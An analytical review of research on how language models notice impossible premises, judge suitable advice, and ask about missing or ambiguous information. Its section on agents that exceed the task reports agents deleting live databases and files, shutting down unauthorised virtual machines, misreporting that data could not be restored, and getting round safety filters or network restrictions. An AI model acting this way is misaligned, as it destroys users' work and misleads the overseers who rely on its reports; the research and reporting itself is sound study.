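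The main measure is the trap avoidance rate, the share of items on which the model identifies the obstacle and declines. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best rate of the 12 models, at 54.8 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. Eight models scored below 30 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 per cent. There were 207 items that all 12 models failed.

Avoidance fell as the number of distracting figures rose, and more responses mentioned the obstacle only late. Avoidance fell for all four kinds of trap, most steeply for missing prerequisites. However, the comparison is between different items, not between versions of one item with and without extra numbers, so other differences between the items may contribute. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison with 19 scenarios in which only the strength of the misleading cue changed, for example from a car wash 50 metres away to one two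 miles away. Average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0 per cent with the strong cue to 76.1 with a medium one and 84.3 with a weak one. In a separate test, adding a short irrelevant clause, such as the colour of a couch, made almost no difference. A detail that favours the wrong answer seems to do more harm than extra words alone, although one clause about a couch adds much less to a prompt than six numbers do.

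### Noticing the obstacle and carrying on

GLM-5.1 noted the obstacle but did the task anyway in 44.0 per cent of its answers, Kimi-K2 in 42.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5 per cent. Models can similarly recognise that a request is ambiguous without doing anything about it.

Wu and colleagues summarise this with a "sycophancy index", which is 86.2 per cent for GLM-5.1. They describe it as how often the model complies after recognising the obstacle, but they leave out the strict passes, where the model recognised the obstacle and stopped. Including those passes, we can calculate from the published rates that GLM-5.1 recognised the obstacle at some point in about 78 per cent of its answers and complied in 56 per cent of those. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it in about 80 per cent and complied in 17 per cent of those. The two models noticed obstacles almost equally often, so most of the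 difference in their avoidance rates comes from what they did afterwards. The judge also read any reasoning that a model exposed, so users might not have seen all of these recognitions.

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers took the cases of sycophantic compliance from four models and questioned each model again in three ways:

- They put a hint before the original message that the task might be impossible, and asked for a one-sentence verdict on that first. This turned 60.1 per cent of a Claude model's cases into strict passes, and between 89.6 and 98.8 per cent for the other three.
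- They announced that the message was a trap and asked the model to find the impossible premise. Between 90.4 and 98.9 per cent became strict passes.
- They dropped the message altogether, presented the one-sentence statement of the obstacle and asked whether it was true. Between 90.1 and 96.5 per cent became strict passes.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models have. The third method is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the sentence already states the obstacle and a model only has to agree. Similar but false statements would have shown whether the models were simply agreeing. The re-questioning also left out the hard fails.

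### Telling the model to check first

The prompt-only remedy fills part of that gap. The researchers placed one of three short instructions before every message and reran the whole benchmark on two models. The first instruction was to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's real-world requirements, and to say so and stop if they did not. The second was to judge feasibility in fixed steps. The third was a warning that the question might contain an impossible premise.

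| Avoidance rate | No instruction | Check requirements | Fixed steps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 57.4% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.4% | 42.5% | 32.1% | 34.7% |

With the first instruction, GLM-5.1's hard-fail rate dropped from 27.1 to 0.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 43.0 to 5.0 per cent. Because the instruction didn't reveal what the obstacle was, these results are better evidence than the re-questioning that the models knew enough to see most of the obstacles. But even with the instruction, GLM-5.1 still failed to avoid 43 per cent of the traps, although it raised almost every obstacle.

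A similar method works on the car wash question itself. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Accuracy over 20 trials rose from 0 to 85 per cent. Giving the model details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy only to 30 per cent, so stating the goal helped more than adding facts. The gain can shrink or disappear in a real product, where developers put their own long instructions before the user's message. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same method on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, the method produced the right answer in all 100 trials, but it succeeded in 0 of 20 trials inside one longer prompt and 6 of 20 inside another.

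### Understanding or caution

The right response to every item in SaliTrap is to object, so an assistant that objected to every request with a plausible explanation would get a perfect score. It would be useless for ordinary requests that have no hidden obstacle. A higher avoidance rate might therefore mean that a model has become better at spotting obstacles, or only that it objects more readily.

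Li and colleagues separate these possibilities with CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions in which the two versions differ in one fact. In one pair, the user has to move either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp, which is not. The selectivity score is the rate at which a model chooses the more demanding action when the requirement applies, minus the rate at which it does so when the requirement is absent. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0.

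| | Requirement applies | Requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied a requirement that did not exist more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but came only fourth in selectivity, because it recommended the demanding action in 18 per cent of the cases that did not call for it. The human figures are somewhat inflated, since the researchers used the same people's ratings to choose the questions. However, the researchers finalised the questions before testing any model on them, so CORE-100 does not over-represent questions that models get wrong.

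The models still did worst on the car-wash type, where something had to be physically present at the destination. They chose correctly in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other requirements, such as a shop being open or offering the service. So the original weakness is real, but narrower than a general failure to account for unstated requirements.

Prompts had much less effect on these pairs. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably raised selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to first list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy where the requirement applied, but raised its rate of unnecessary caution by about five percentage points. This does not prove that the SaliTrap remedy has the same side effect, because the instructions differ and some of the models had little room to improve.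 Wu and colleagues did not test their remedy on feasible tasks, which would have shown whether it has that side effect.

### Would a person object?

SaliTrap has no human baseline. The 207 items that every model failed may be hard for people as well, or badly written. A language model rated how natural the messages sounded and gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5, but some are very strange. The sand message specifies that the funnel must stay open, which a sincere customer would have no reason to add. The compass message describes a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, about the strength of a hospital MRI scanner, within a 2-kilometre radius.

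A person who received such a message might take it for a joke or an arithmetic exercise, since school problems often have unlikely premises and a pupil who refuses to calculate gets no marks. Most SaliTrap items leave the model nothing to do but object. The car wash question is different because the user has an achievable goal and one of the two options achieves it.

When the user could be joking or could want a real answer, a sensible reply might be "An open funnel won't hold sand, but with a bucket of the same capacity you would need 38 trips." The labels fit this reply poorly, because a judge could give it the same label, sycophantic compliance, as replies that mention the obstacle in passing and then plan the whole job around the funnel. The avoidance rate therefore understates how often a user would learn of the problem.

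How the items were chosen also affects the ranking. Each item had to be one that a target model failed, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as the target. All four were later among the 12 models evaluated, and this selection probably lowered their scores relative to the other eight. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote and judged items during construction, which could have raised or lowered its score. The researchers kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 items may represent as few as 229 separate situations.

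### Easy questions and newer models

Kelly and colleagues checked their questions against people. Four people attempted each original question without a calculator or a search engine, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three answered correctly. People answered 90.8 per cent of the remaining original questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on a single try, though its figure also covers three variants of each question that people did not attempt. People accept false premises too. Three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

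The benchmark also measures consistency more strictly than repeating the car wash question ten times does. A model answers each question six times, and its score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. One wrong answer lowers the score from 1 to 1/3, and two lower it to 1/15. The researchers then multiply together the scores for four closely related questions. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, or 76.9 per cent if refusals and unfinished answers count as correct.

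A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail close variants of it, which suggests that the mistakes rarely came from a missing ability. Different models tended to fail on the same wording, so many of the mistakes were not random either. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

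The amount of reasoning also matters. In IBM's article, the scientist Chris Hay attributes the car wash failures mostly to smaller models and to models with "thinking" switched off. The results of Kelly and colleagues partly support this. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent at a low reasoning setting, and across the models, scores fell much more on text and symbols than on images.

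These results are encouraging about the newest models, but they provide little evidence about hidden requirements, because only 16 of the 544 questions test common-sense and physical reasoning and another 12 test implied meaning or practical intent. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so it is unknown how often those models would plan the trips with the funnel.

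## What is possible and what is suitable

Advice to carry sand in an open funnel is bad because the sand would fall out. Advice can also be bad when the recommended action would work. Sorting actions into three nested sets helps describe such cases. Workable actions would achieve what the user literally asked for. Permitted actions are the workable ones that no law, rule or instruction forbids. Suitable actions are the permitted ones that also fit the person's purpose, role and circumstances.

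Suppose a manager, Helen, writes to an assistant late on a Sunday, "Tell Tom he didn't get the job." Tom has sat two desks away from her for nine years and had applied for promotion. The assistant can send email from her account, and a polite two-line message would tell Tom the result. Sending it is also permitted, since Helen made the decision and asked for the message, and her company has no rule about how to tell internal candidates. But Tom would get the news alone on a Sunday night and have to face Helen in the morning. A thoughtful secretary would suggest that she tell him in person and offer to clear half an hour on Monday. The same email would be fine for an outside applicant whom Helen had met once.

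This differs from a safety refusal. Developers train models to decline some requests, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, because answering could cause harm. Helen's request is harmless in that sense. A rule strict enough to block the email to Tom would probably also block the one to the outside applicant. Helen still has to do the task, and a refusal wouldn't help her find a better way to do it.

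### Where standards of suitability come from

Why the email suits one applicant and not the other is partly a question about social norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use "appropriateness" for the standards that tell people how to act, speak and dress. They list five properties that a theory of it has to explain:

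- It depends on context, which includes the situation, the roles and identities of the people involved, and their culture. Someone may joke about their own father's faults, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence.
- It is arbitrary, in the sense that a community could have settled on a different standard, such as another colour for funerals. People may still care about it intensely. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution over whether to cross themselves with two fingers or three.
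- People usually follow it automatically. Two colleagues chatting on their way to class avoid the subject of the junior one's promotion without having to think about it. They deliberate more in unfamiliar cases, such as whether to phone an old friend in a country whose customs they don't know.
- It can change quickly, though some norms last for generations. In one experiment that the paper cites, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25 per cent.
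- Approval and disapproval enforce it, often through gossip and criticism.

Leibo and colleagues build on the "logic of appropriateness" of the political scientists March and Olsen. On this view, a person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Leibo and colleagues add that people answer these questions largely by completing patterns, much as a language model does. Helen is a manager with disappointing news for a long-standing colleague. Managers usually deliver such news face to face, so she can decide to do the same without working out the consequences of each option.

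The theory explains Helen's case better than it explains the stairlift case. Even if a whole town approved of stairlifts for keen hill-walkers, the father would still have no use for one. Likewise, a drug that is dangerous for a patient is unsuitable for that patient even if everyone approves of it. Suitability depends on facts about a person's needs as well as on norms, and the arbitrariness applies only to the norms.

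Leibo and colleagues are optimistic about how much language models have learned. Earlier safety researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. A language model has already learned that a phone is more likely to belong to someone, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. But it lacks context. It has only what it has been told about who the user is and why they are asking, and it can't even tell whether it is addressing one person or a crowd. They blame this lack of context for the bland, corporate tone of many chatbots, and treat refusing too often as just as serious a problem as saying something offensive.

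People and programs that judge text can lack context too. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that both human moderators and automatic filters flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Filters also tend to rate drag queens' posts as toxic when the queens' own community reads them as playful. Similarly, someone hired to rate assistants' replies who didn't know about the nine years would see Helen's email as a courteous message that did what she asked.

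### Professional norms

Professions write down many of their norms, so researchers can score answers against them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, used 24 codes and other official standards to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security, and the requirements differ. A doctor should normally tell a patient the whole truth, but may withhold something if hearing it would itself cause the patient serious harm. A lawyer owes honesty to the court first, and has no equivalent duty to volunteer bad news to a client.

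The codes also show that the three sets do not always nest. According to the paper, the American Nurses Association holds that keeping a patient's confidence can be ethically justified even when the state requires a report. In such a case, the most suitable action would be one the law forbids.

The main test has 107 scenarios, of which 80 test a default rule, 24 test documented exceptions and three are borderline. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. Three language models scored each answer 1 if the recommended action matched the professional norm, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't. The average score was 95.9 per cent, and the weakest combination of value and profession, confidentiality in medicine, scored 90.6 per cent. This is good evidence that models can adapt a general value to a particular profession.

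The judges also classified the reasons that the models gave. On average, 46.1 per cent of answers cited the relevant professional framework, ranging from 25.6 per cent for Gemma 2 27B to 76.9 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the others appealed to a general principle. Such answers may still be acceptable, since a doctor who tells the truth because patients deserve it has done what the code requires. The percentages depend on the judge. One judge found the right framework in 28.9 per cent of answers and another in 50.6 per cent, although all three agreed on which models ranked highest and lowest.

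In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied the stakes without crossing any threshold at which the professional rule would change, so the right action stayed the same. The models' answers matched the rule 93.7 per cent of the time at high stakes and 83.4 per cent at low stakes. On honesty in medicine, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100 per cent at high stakes to 8.8 per cent at low stakes. But on medical confidentiality, ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30.0 per cent at high stakes. In both cases the models disclosed more when the matter looked graver, which suggests that they were responding partly to its seriousness and not only to the rule. Naming the profession in the prompt, or asking the model to decide rather than advise, made only about one percentage point of difference.

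No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the codes. The scenarios may also be easier than real conversations. In one of them, the model plays a doctor whose patient asks directly whether an operation will affect their return to a physically demanding job that they love. According to the prompt, the honest answer is considerably worse than the patient hopes, so the model only has to decide whether to say so. A real patient might ask only "When will I be back to normal?", and an assistant would have to realise that "normal" could include heavy physical work. Even the versions that didn't name the profession supplied the other facts, whereas Helen's message left out everything that made the email a bad idea.

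### Treatments and the people who ask about them

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, examined what 41 models recommend for mental health problems. They wrote 19 short cases, each in three versions, in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. They paired each version with each of five questions: what the model would recommend, and whether it would recommend any medication, any therapy, any procedure or any app. They ran every prompt three times on each model, which produced 35,055 replies. For the same cases, 29 of the models also rated long lists of treatments as a first choice, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent).

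The models mostly recommended options they rated well. After the open question, 239 options were each recommended in at least 5 per cent of replies, and only eight of them had an average rating below zero. When the question named a type of treatment, 136 of 777 such options had an average rating below zero, and more than half of these were procedures. Depending on the model, between 3 and 14 per cent of recommendations were options that the same model had rated below zero for the same case.

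Those figures make the advice look worse than it was. Deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes in the brain, had an average rating of −1.8 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Models recommended it in 95 per cent of replies to the question about procedures and 13 per cent of those to the open question. But in 382 of the 408 replies that mentioned it, the models reserved it for illness that had not responded to other treatment. A psychiatrist could think it a terrible first treatment but reasonable as a last resort. Flathers and colleagues also did not define correct answers, so the audit can't show how many of the recommendations were wrong.

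It does show that the question affects what models bring up. One case described ordinary stress that probably needed no treatment, and doing nothing came first or tied for first in 93 per cent of the ratings. Only 6.5 per cent of replies to the open question recommended the meditation app Headspace, compared with 84 per cent when the question was whether there were any apps to recommend, although models could have answered "no". The harm here is small, and the models rated Headspace at +2.2 for this case.

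Advice also changed with the role of the person asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, models recommended it to clinicians 92 per cent of the time, to relatives 36 per cent and to patients 18 per cent. They gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians and 4 of 265 mentions to the others. Leaving out the dose seems suitable, because a patient needs a prescriber anyway, but leaving out the drug is harder to defend. Models told patients about it 79 per cent of the time when they asked about medication, but a patient who doesn't know that such a drug exists may not think to ask. Role may not explain all of the difference, because the clinicians' versions always named the disorder and most of the others only described symptoms.

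Flathers and colleagues also used clear-cut cases and didn't test whether the models could tell from the patient's own words which disorder the patient had. The models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks. But loss of control over eating is not unique to binge-eating disorder, so recommending the drug is suitable only if the model can tell which disorder the patient has.

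### Unusual users

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that a model's most probable reply can be dangerous for some psychiatric patients, even though it would help almost anyone else. That reply tends to suit the people who would typically send a given message, but these patients mean something different by the message or understand the reply differently.

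One example is a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be sensible if a cartel really were chasing them, but here it would reinforce the delusion.

Checking facts wouldn't be enough. A model can't tell from one sentence whether a cartel is after the user. Even if it knew the belief was false, it would still have to decide whether to acknowledge how much the belief matters to the user, challenge it or gently change the subject. Psychiatrists use all three approaches, depending on the patient, but playing along with the delusion is generally harmful.

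This argument relies on an imagined patient and doesn't show how often models fail in this way. Its weak point is the link between typical replies and typical users, because the most probable reply depends on the whole conversation and on post-training. If a user mentions a diagnosis, a careful answer may become the typical one. The cartel message is hard because it contains no such sign. A human stranger who received it by text would be in much the same position, although a psychiatrist in the room could also watch and listen to the patient. Garcia and colleagues accept that better prompts and further training can reduce the problem, but they don't think it can be eliminated. They recommend introducing such systems in reversible stages.

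### When extra facts make advice worse

To remedy missing context, Leibo and colleagues suggest giving assistants the user's region and role, the day's news and even the weather. Askour and Merimi (2026) found in *When More Data Is Not Enough* that added facts help only if they are relevant to the request. They studied facts a business holds about what is "possible, permitted, or advisable now", a division close to the three sets.

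The researchers used the catalogue of a home-furnishing retailer in Saudi Arabia and two invented customers, each wanting to renovate a bedroom and make it feel more spacious. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, searched the catalogue and ranked 25 products. They supplied five facts in all 32 combinations and ran each combination five times per customer.

| Fact supplied | Relevant to the request? | Average change in score |
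|---|---|---|
| A competitor has a bedroom promotion | Yes | +0.029 |
| Mirrors are a trend on TikTok | Yes, but the request already suggests mirrors | +0.012 |
| There is a summer problem with candles | No | −0.029 |
| A sofa supplier has gone bankrupt | No | −0.007 |
| The retailer wants to reduce its wallpaper stock | No | −0.060 |

The score averages three parts: whether the products served the customer's request, whether they reflected the relevant facts, and whether they stayed within the service's rules. With no added facts, the parts were 0.99, 0.48 and 1.00, for a score of 0.82. A relevant fact raised the score by 0.023 on average and an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.034, even though the model had instructions not to force irrelevant facts into its recommendations.

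The most damaging item on the final list was wallpaper, which the service's rules excluded. That rule was in the search instructions but not the ranking instructions, so once wallpaper was among the candidates, nothing removed it. The customers' request stayed almost intact throughout, and a customer looking at the list might not have noticed anything wrong.

The effects are small and come from one request and mainly one small model, though a check of 50 cases with GPT-6 Astra found effects in the same direction. The researchers also decided which facts counted as relevant after looking at 43 of the 320 runs. The score partly measures the retailer's interests. A list gained points for beds and bedside tables in neutral colours because they responded to the competitor's promotion, but more beds don't obviously help someone who wants a room to feel bigger. The wallpaper result is more persuasive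 because it involved breaking an explicit rule.

### Agents that exceed the task

An agent can carry out an unsuitable action itself. The software may also allow an action that the user has not authorised, so "permitted" has two meanings for agents.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. As Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had imposed a freeze on all changes, so the deletion was forbidden as well as unsuitable, but the agent had the access it needed. The agent wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored, and he recovered it himself. It also wrote that it had panicked, but that statement is more generated text and is weak evidence about why the deletion happened. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically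 separate test databases from live ones, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement because it removes the access.

A year later, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded similar complaints from several developers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases in which the model, running with full access to a computer, tried to change the setting for a temporary folder and deleted the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. This looks more like a slip than a decision that the files were unimportant, but a careful engineer would check what a command will delete before running it.

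OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with it, describes a clearer failure of judgement. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and shut down work that was running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A janitor who couldn't find the three rooms he had been told to clear would not clear three others instead. Leibo and colleagues may be right to be optimistic about models' knowledge of common sense, but an agent with that knowledge won't necessarily act on it.

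Anthropic reports evidence of the same gap in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and analyses of its internal activity indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, teaching it more about what is acceptable would not prevent them. This behaviour resembles that of the models that noted an obstacle in a request and did the task anyway.

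Developers describe such behaviour as rare. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. These attempts were meant to finish the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal. A milder form of overstepping is doing more work than the task needs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic lists this among the model's limitations.

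A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be riskier. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's concerns about Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that it came closest to behaving as intended, and also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people find its methods harder to check and have an incentive to supervise it less.

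## Recognising that information is missing

GPT-5.6 could have avoided shutting down the wrong virtual machines by asking the user, but the right response to missing information depends on who can supply it. In the case of the father who is moving in, only the family knows how well he walks, so the assistant has to ask. The council publishes its rules on grants, so an assistant with a web browser should look them up rather than ask the family. Nobody knows whether the father will still manage the stairs in five years. The assistant can only say so, and perhaps suggest changes that would suit him either way.

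These boundaries depend on the assistant's tools. An agent that can search the family's email may find the tenancy agreement there, while a chatbot has to ask who owns the home. *PassiveQA* (2026) proposes that a model answer when nothing is missing, ask when the missing information is recoverable, and abstain when it isn't. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five responses to a problem with a missing premise: silently inventing the premise, stating an assumption openly, abstaining, giving a conditional answer ("if he can climb stairs, then..."), and asking. It ranks asking and conditional answers above a general refusal.

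### Ambiguity and incompleteness

Some requests have several readings. "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film, and each reading has a definite answer. Other requests have only one reading but leave out a fact needed to answer them. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't work out how many she has left without knowing how many she started with.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous requests from incomplete ones by dividing problem-solving into two stages. The solver first translates the request into variables and rules that connect them, and then computes the answer. An ambiguous request has more than one possible translation. An incomplete request, which the paper calls underspecified, has a single translation that lacks a needed value or rule. An assistant can often deal with ambiguity by answering every reading, as with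 the three films, but it can't usefully list every number of eggs that Janet might have had.

Ambiguity and missing information are sometimes hard to tell apart. "Who was the president?" might have a different meaning for each year, or it might have one meaning and lack a date.

### One missing fact

QuestBench treats an incomplete request as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has five parts. Suppose a customer wants to know the total price of an order of mugs:

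| Part | Meaning | Mug order |
|---|---|---|
| X | The variables | Unit price p, quantity q, tax rate t, colour c, total y |
| D | The values each variable can take | For q, whole numbers; for c, red or blue |
| C | The constraints, or rules connecting the variables | y = p × q × (1 + t) |
| A | The known values | p = £4, t = 20% |
| y | The target | The total |

A problem is underspecified if its constraints and known values do not determine the target. For example, if mugs cost £4.80 each in either colour, the total is y = 4.80 × q, which could be £4.80 or £480 when the quantity q is unknown. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. Quantity and colour together are sufficient here, but so is quantity alone, so the model needs to ask how many mugs and asking about colour is unnecessary.

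Whether the assistant needs to ask a question depends on the constraints. If red mugs cost more than blue ones, the assistant would no longer know the unit price and would need two more facts.

Each problem in QuestBench can be solved with one more fact, except for some planning problems that need no question. The model picks a question from a list. In the logic tasks, rules connect the traits of an imaginary person, and the model has to find which trait it must ask about to work out whether she has another. In the planning tasks, the starting positions of toy blocks are partly unknown, and the model needs the missing fact to find the shortest way to rearrange them. The maths tasks are school problems with one necessary number missing, written as equations or in words.

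| | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of variables | 37.9 | 46.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average search depth | 4.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Search program, depth 10 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

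Search depth is the number of steps needed to work back from the target to the missing fact. In the mug order, the depth is one because the total depends directly on the quantity. In the logic tasks, accuracy tended to fall as depth increased, though the correlations were weak (−0.15 to −0.28). In the planning tasks, depth made almost no difference. An ordinary search program that could go ten steps deep solved nearly all the tasks, so the hard ones required sustained search more than insight.

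Models that could solve a complete problem could not always identify what was missing from an incomplete one. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but picked the right question for only 27.4 per cent of them. The comparison is a little unfair because the completed problems had true-or-false answers, so a model could get some right by luck.

Noticing a gap was also a separate skill from identifying what was missing. Li, Kim and Wang mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" when they could not work out the answer. In planning, 41.8 per cent of the problems were incomplete, but when the models did not write out their reasoning, GPT-4o said "not sure" 0.7 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6 per cent. Across models and problems, the correlation between success at the two skills was only about 0.1 in logic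 and planning, and a little under 0.3 in maths.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. QuestBench also makes the task much easier by supplying the list of possible questions. The message about the father's house came with no such list, so an assistant would have to think of stairs and tenancy itself.

### Judging how much is missing

Most real requests lack more than one fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems that lack up to four facts, and tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in logic, maths, gene regulation, medicine and the game of 20 Questions.

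They measure how incomplete a problem is by k. This is the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be. Suppose a swimming animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, so k is 3 if no smaller set would do. The questioning may end sooner, since a yes to gills leaves only the shark.

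The researchers showed models incomplete logic problems and asked how many facts were missing, from none to four. The models answered "none" for only 0.6 per cent of the problems. However, their estimates were right less than half the time when two or more facts were missing, and when the true number was two, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. The question hints that something is missing, so the rarity of "none" answers is weak evidence of what models notice unprompted. The underestimates are more informative, because a model that estimates that only one fact is missing has a reason to stop after one question.

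Models were worse still at naming the missing facts. No model chose exactly the right set more than 40 per cent of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20 per cent when three were. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only modestly. They answered the logic problems correctly once the researchers supplied the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle.

In full conversations, where a model asks one question at a time and decides when to stop, it may guess the correct answer by luck. In an older medical test, one model answered 60 to 70 per cent of cases correctly from the incomplete opening description alone. Huang and colleagues therefore record whether a model has gathered enough information to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. By this measure, models often stopped asking questions too soon.

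A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions. In logic problems with two or more missing facts, models did nearly as well when they didn't ask about a needed fact until their second question as when they asked about one in their first. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. Models also tended to gather more of the information they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, because each answer could guide the next question.

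In medicine, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually learned every necessary fact. On the project's web page, Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient with arm pain. If the pain is worst in the hand, the next question in the guideline is whether the fingers change colour in the cold, but if it is worst in the forearm, a different question comes next.

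### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) examined whether models ask for clarification when a question has several readings. The study used 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection, of which human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. The collection also includes 2,460 precise rewrites of the ambiguous questions. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate setting, judged whether each one was ambiguous. In a third setting, GPT-5 nano classified the answers by whether they contained a direct answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The researchers ran the tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages.

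When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly labelled between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked simply to answer, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95 per cent of the time, though the smallest Qwen model fell to 78 per cent in one condition. They almost never refused, and no model asked a clarifying question in more than about 5 per cent of its replies. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but do not show it in their answers, and they blame training that rewards confident answers.

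The published figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A model could get full marks on the ambiguous questions by calling every question ambiguous, much as it could by objecting to every item in SaliTrap. The table therefore also shows how often models called clear questions ambiguous, calculated from their accuracy on those questions without passages.

| | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
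|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent. Qwen2.5-14B hardly could, so its 69.7 per cent is poor evidence that it recognised ambiguity. Claude Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. GPT-4o also called about 65 per cent of the precise rewrites ambiguous. When models spotted an ambiguity, they tended to attribute it to a shared name more often than people did. They less often noticed an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer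 could be a continent or a single battle.

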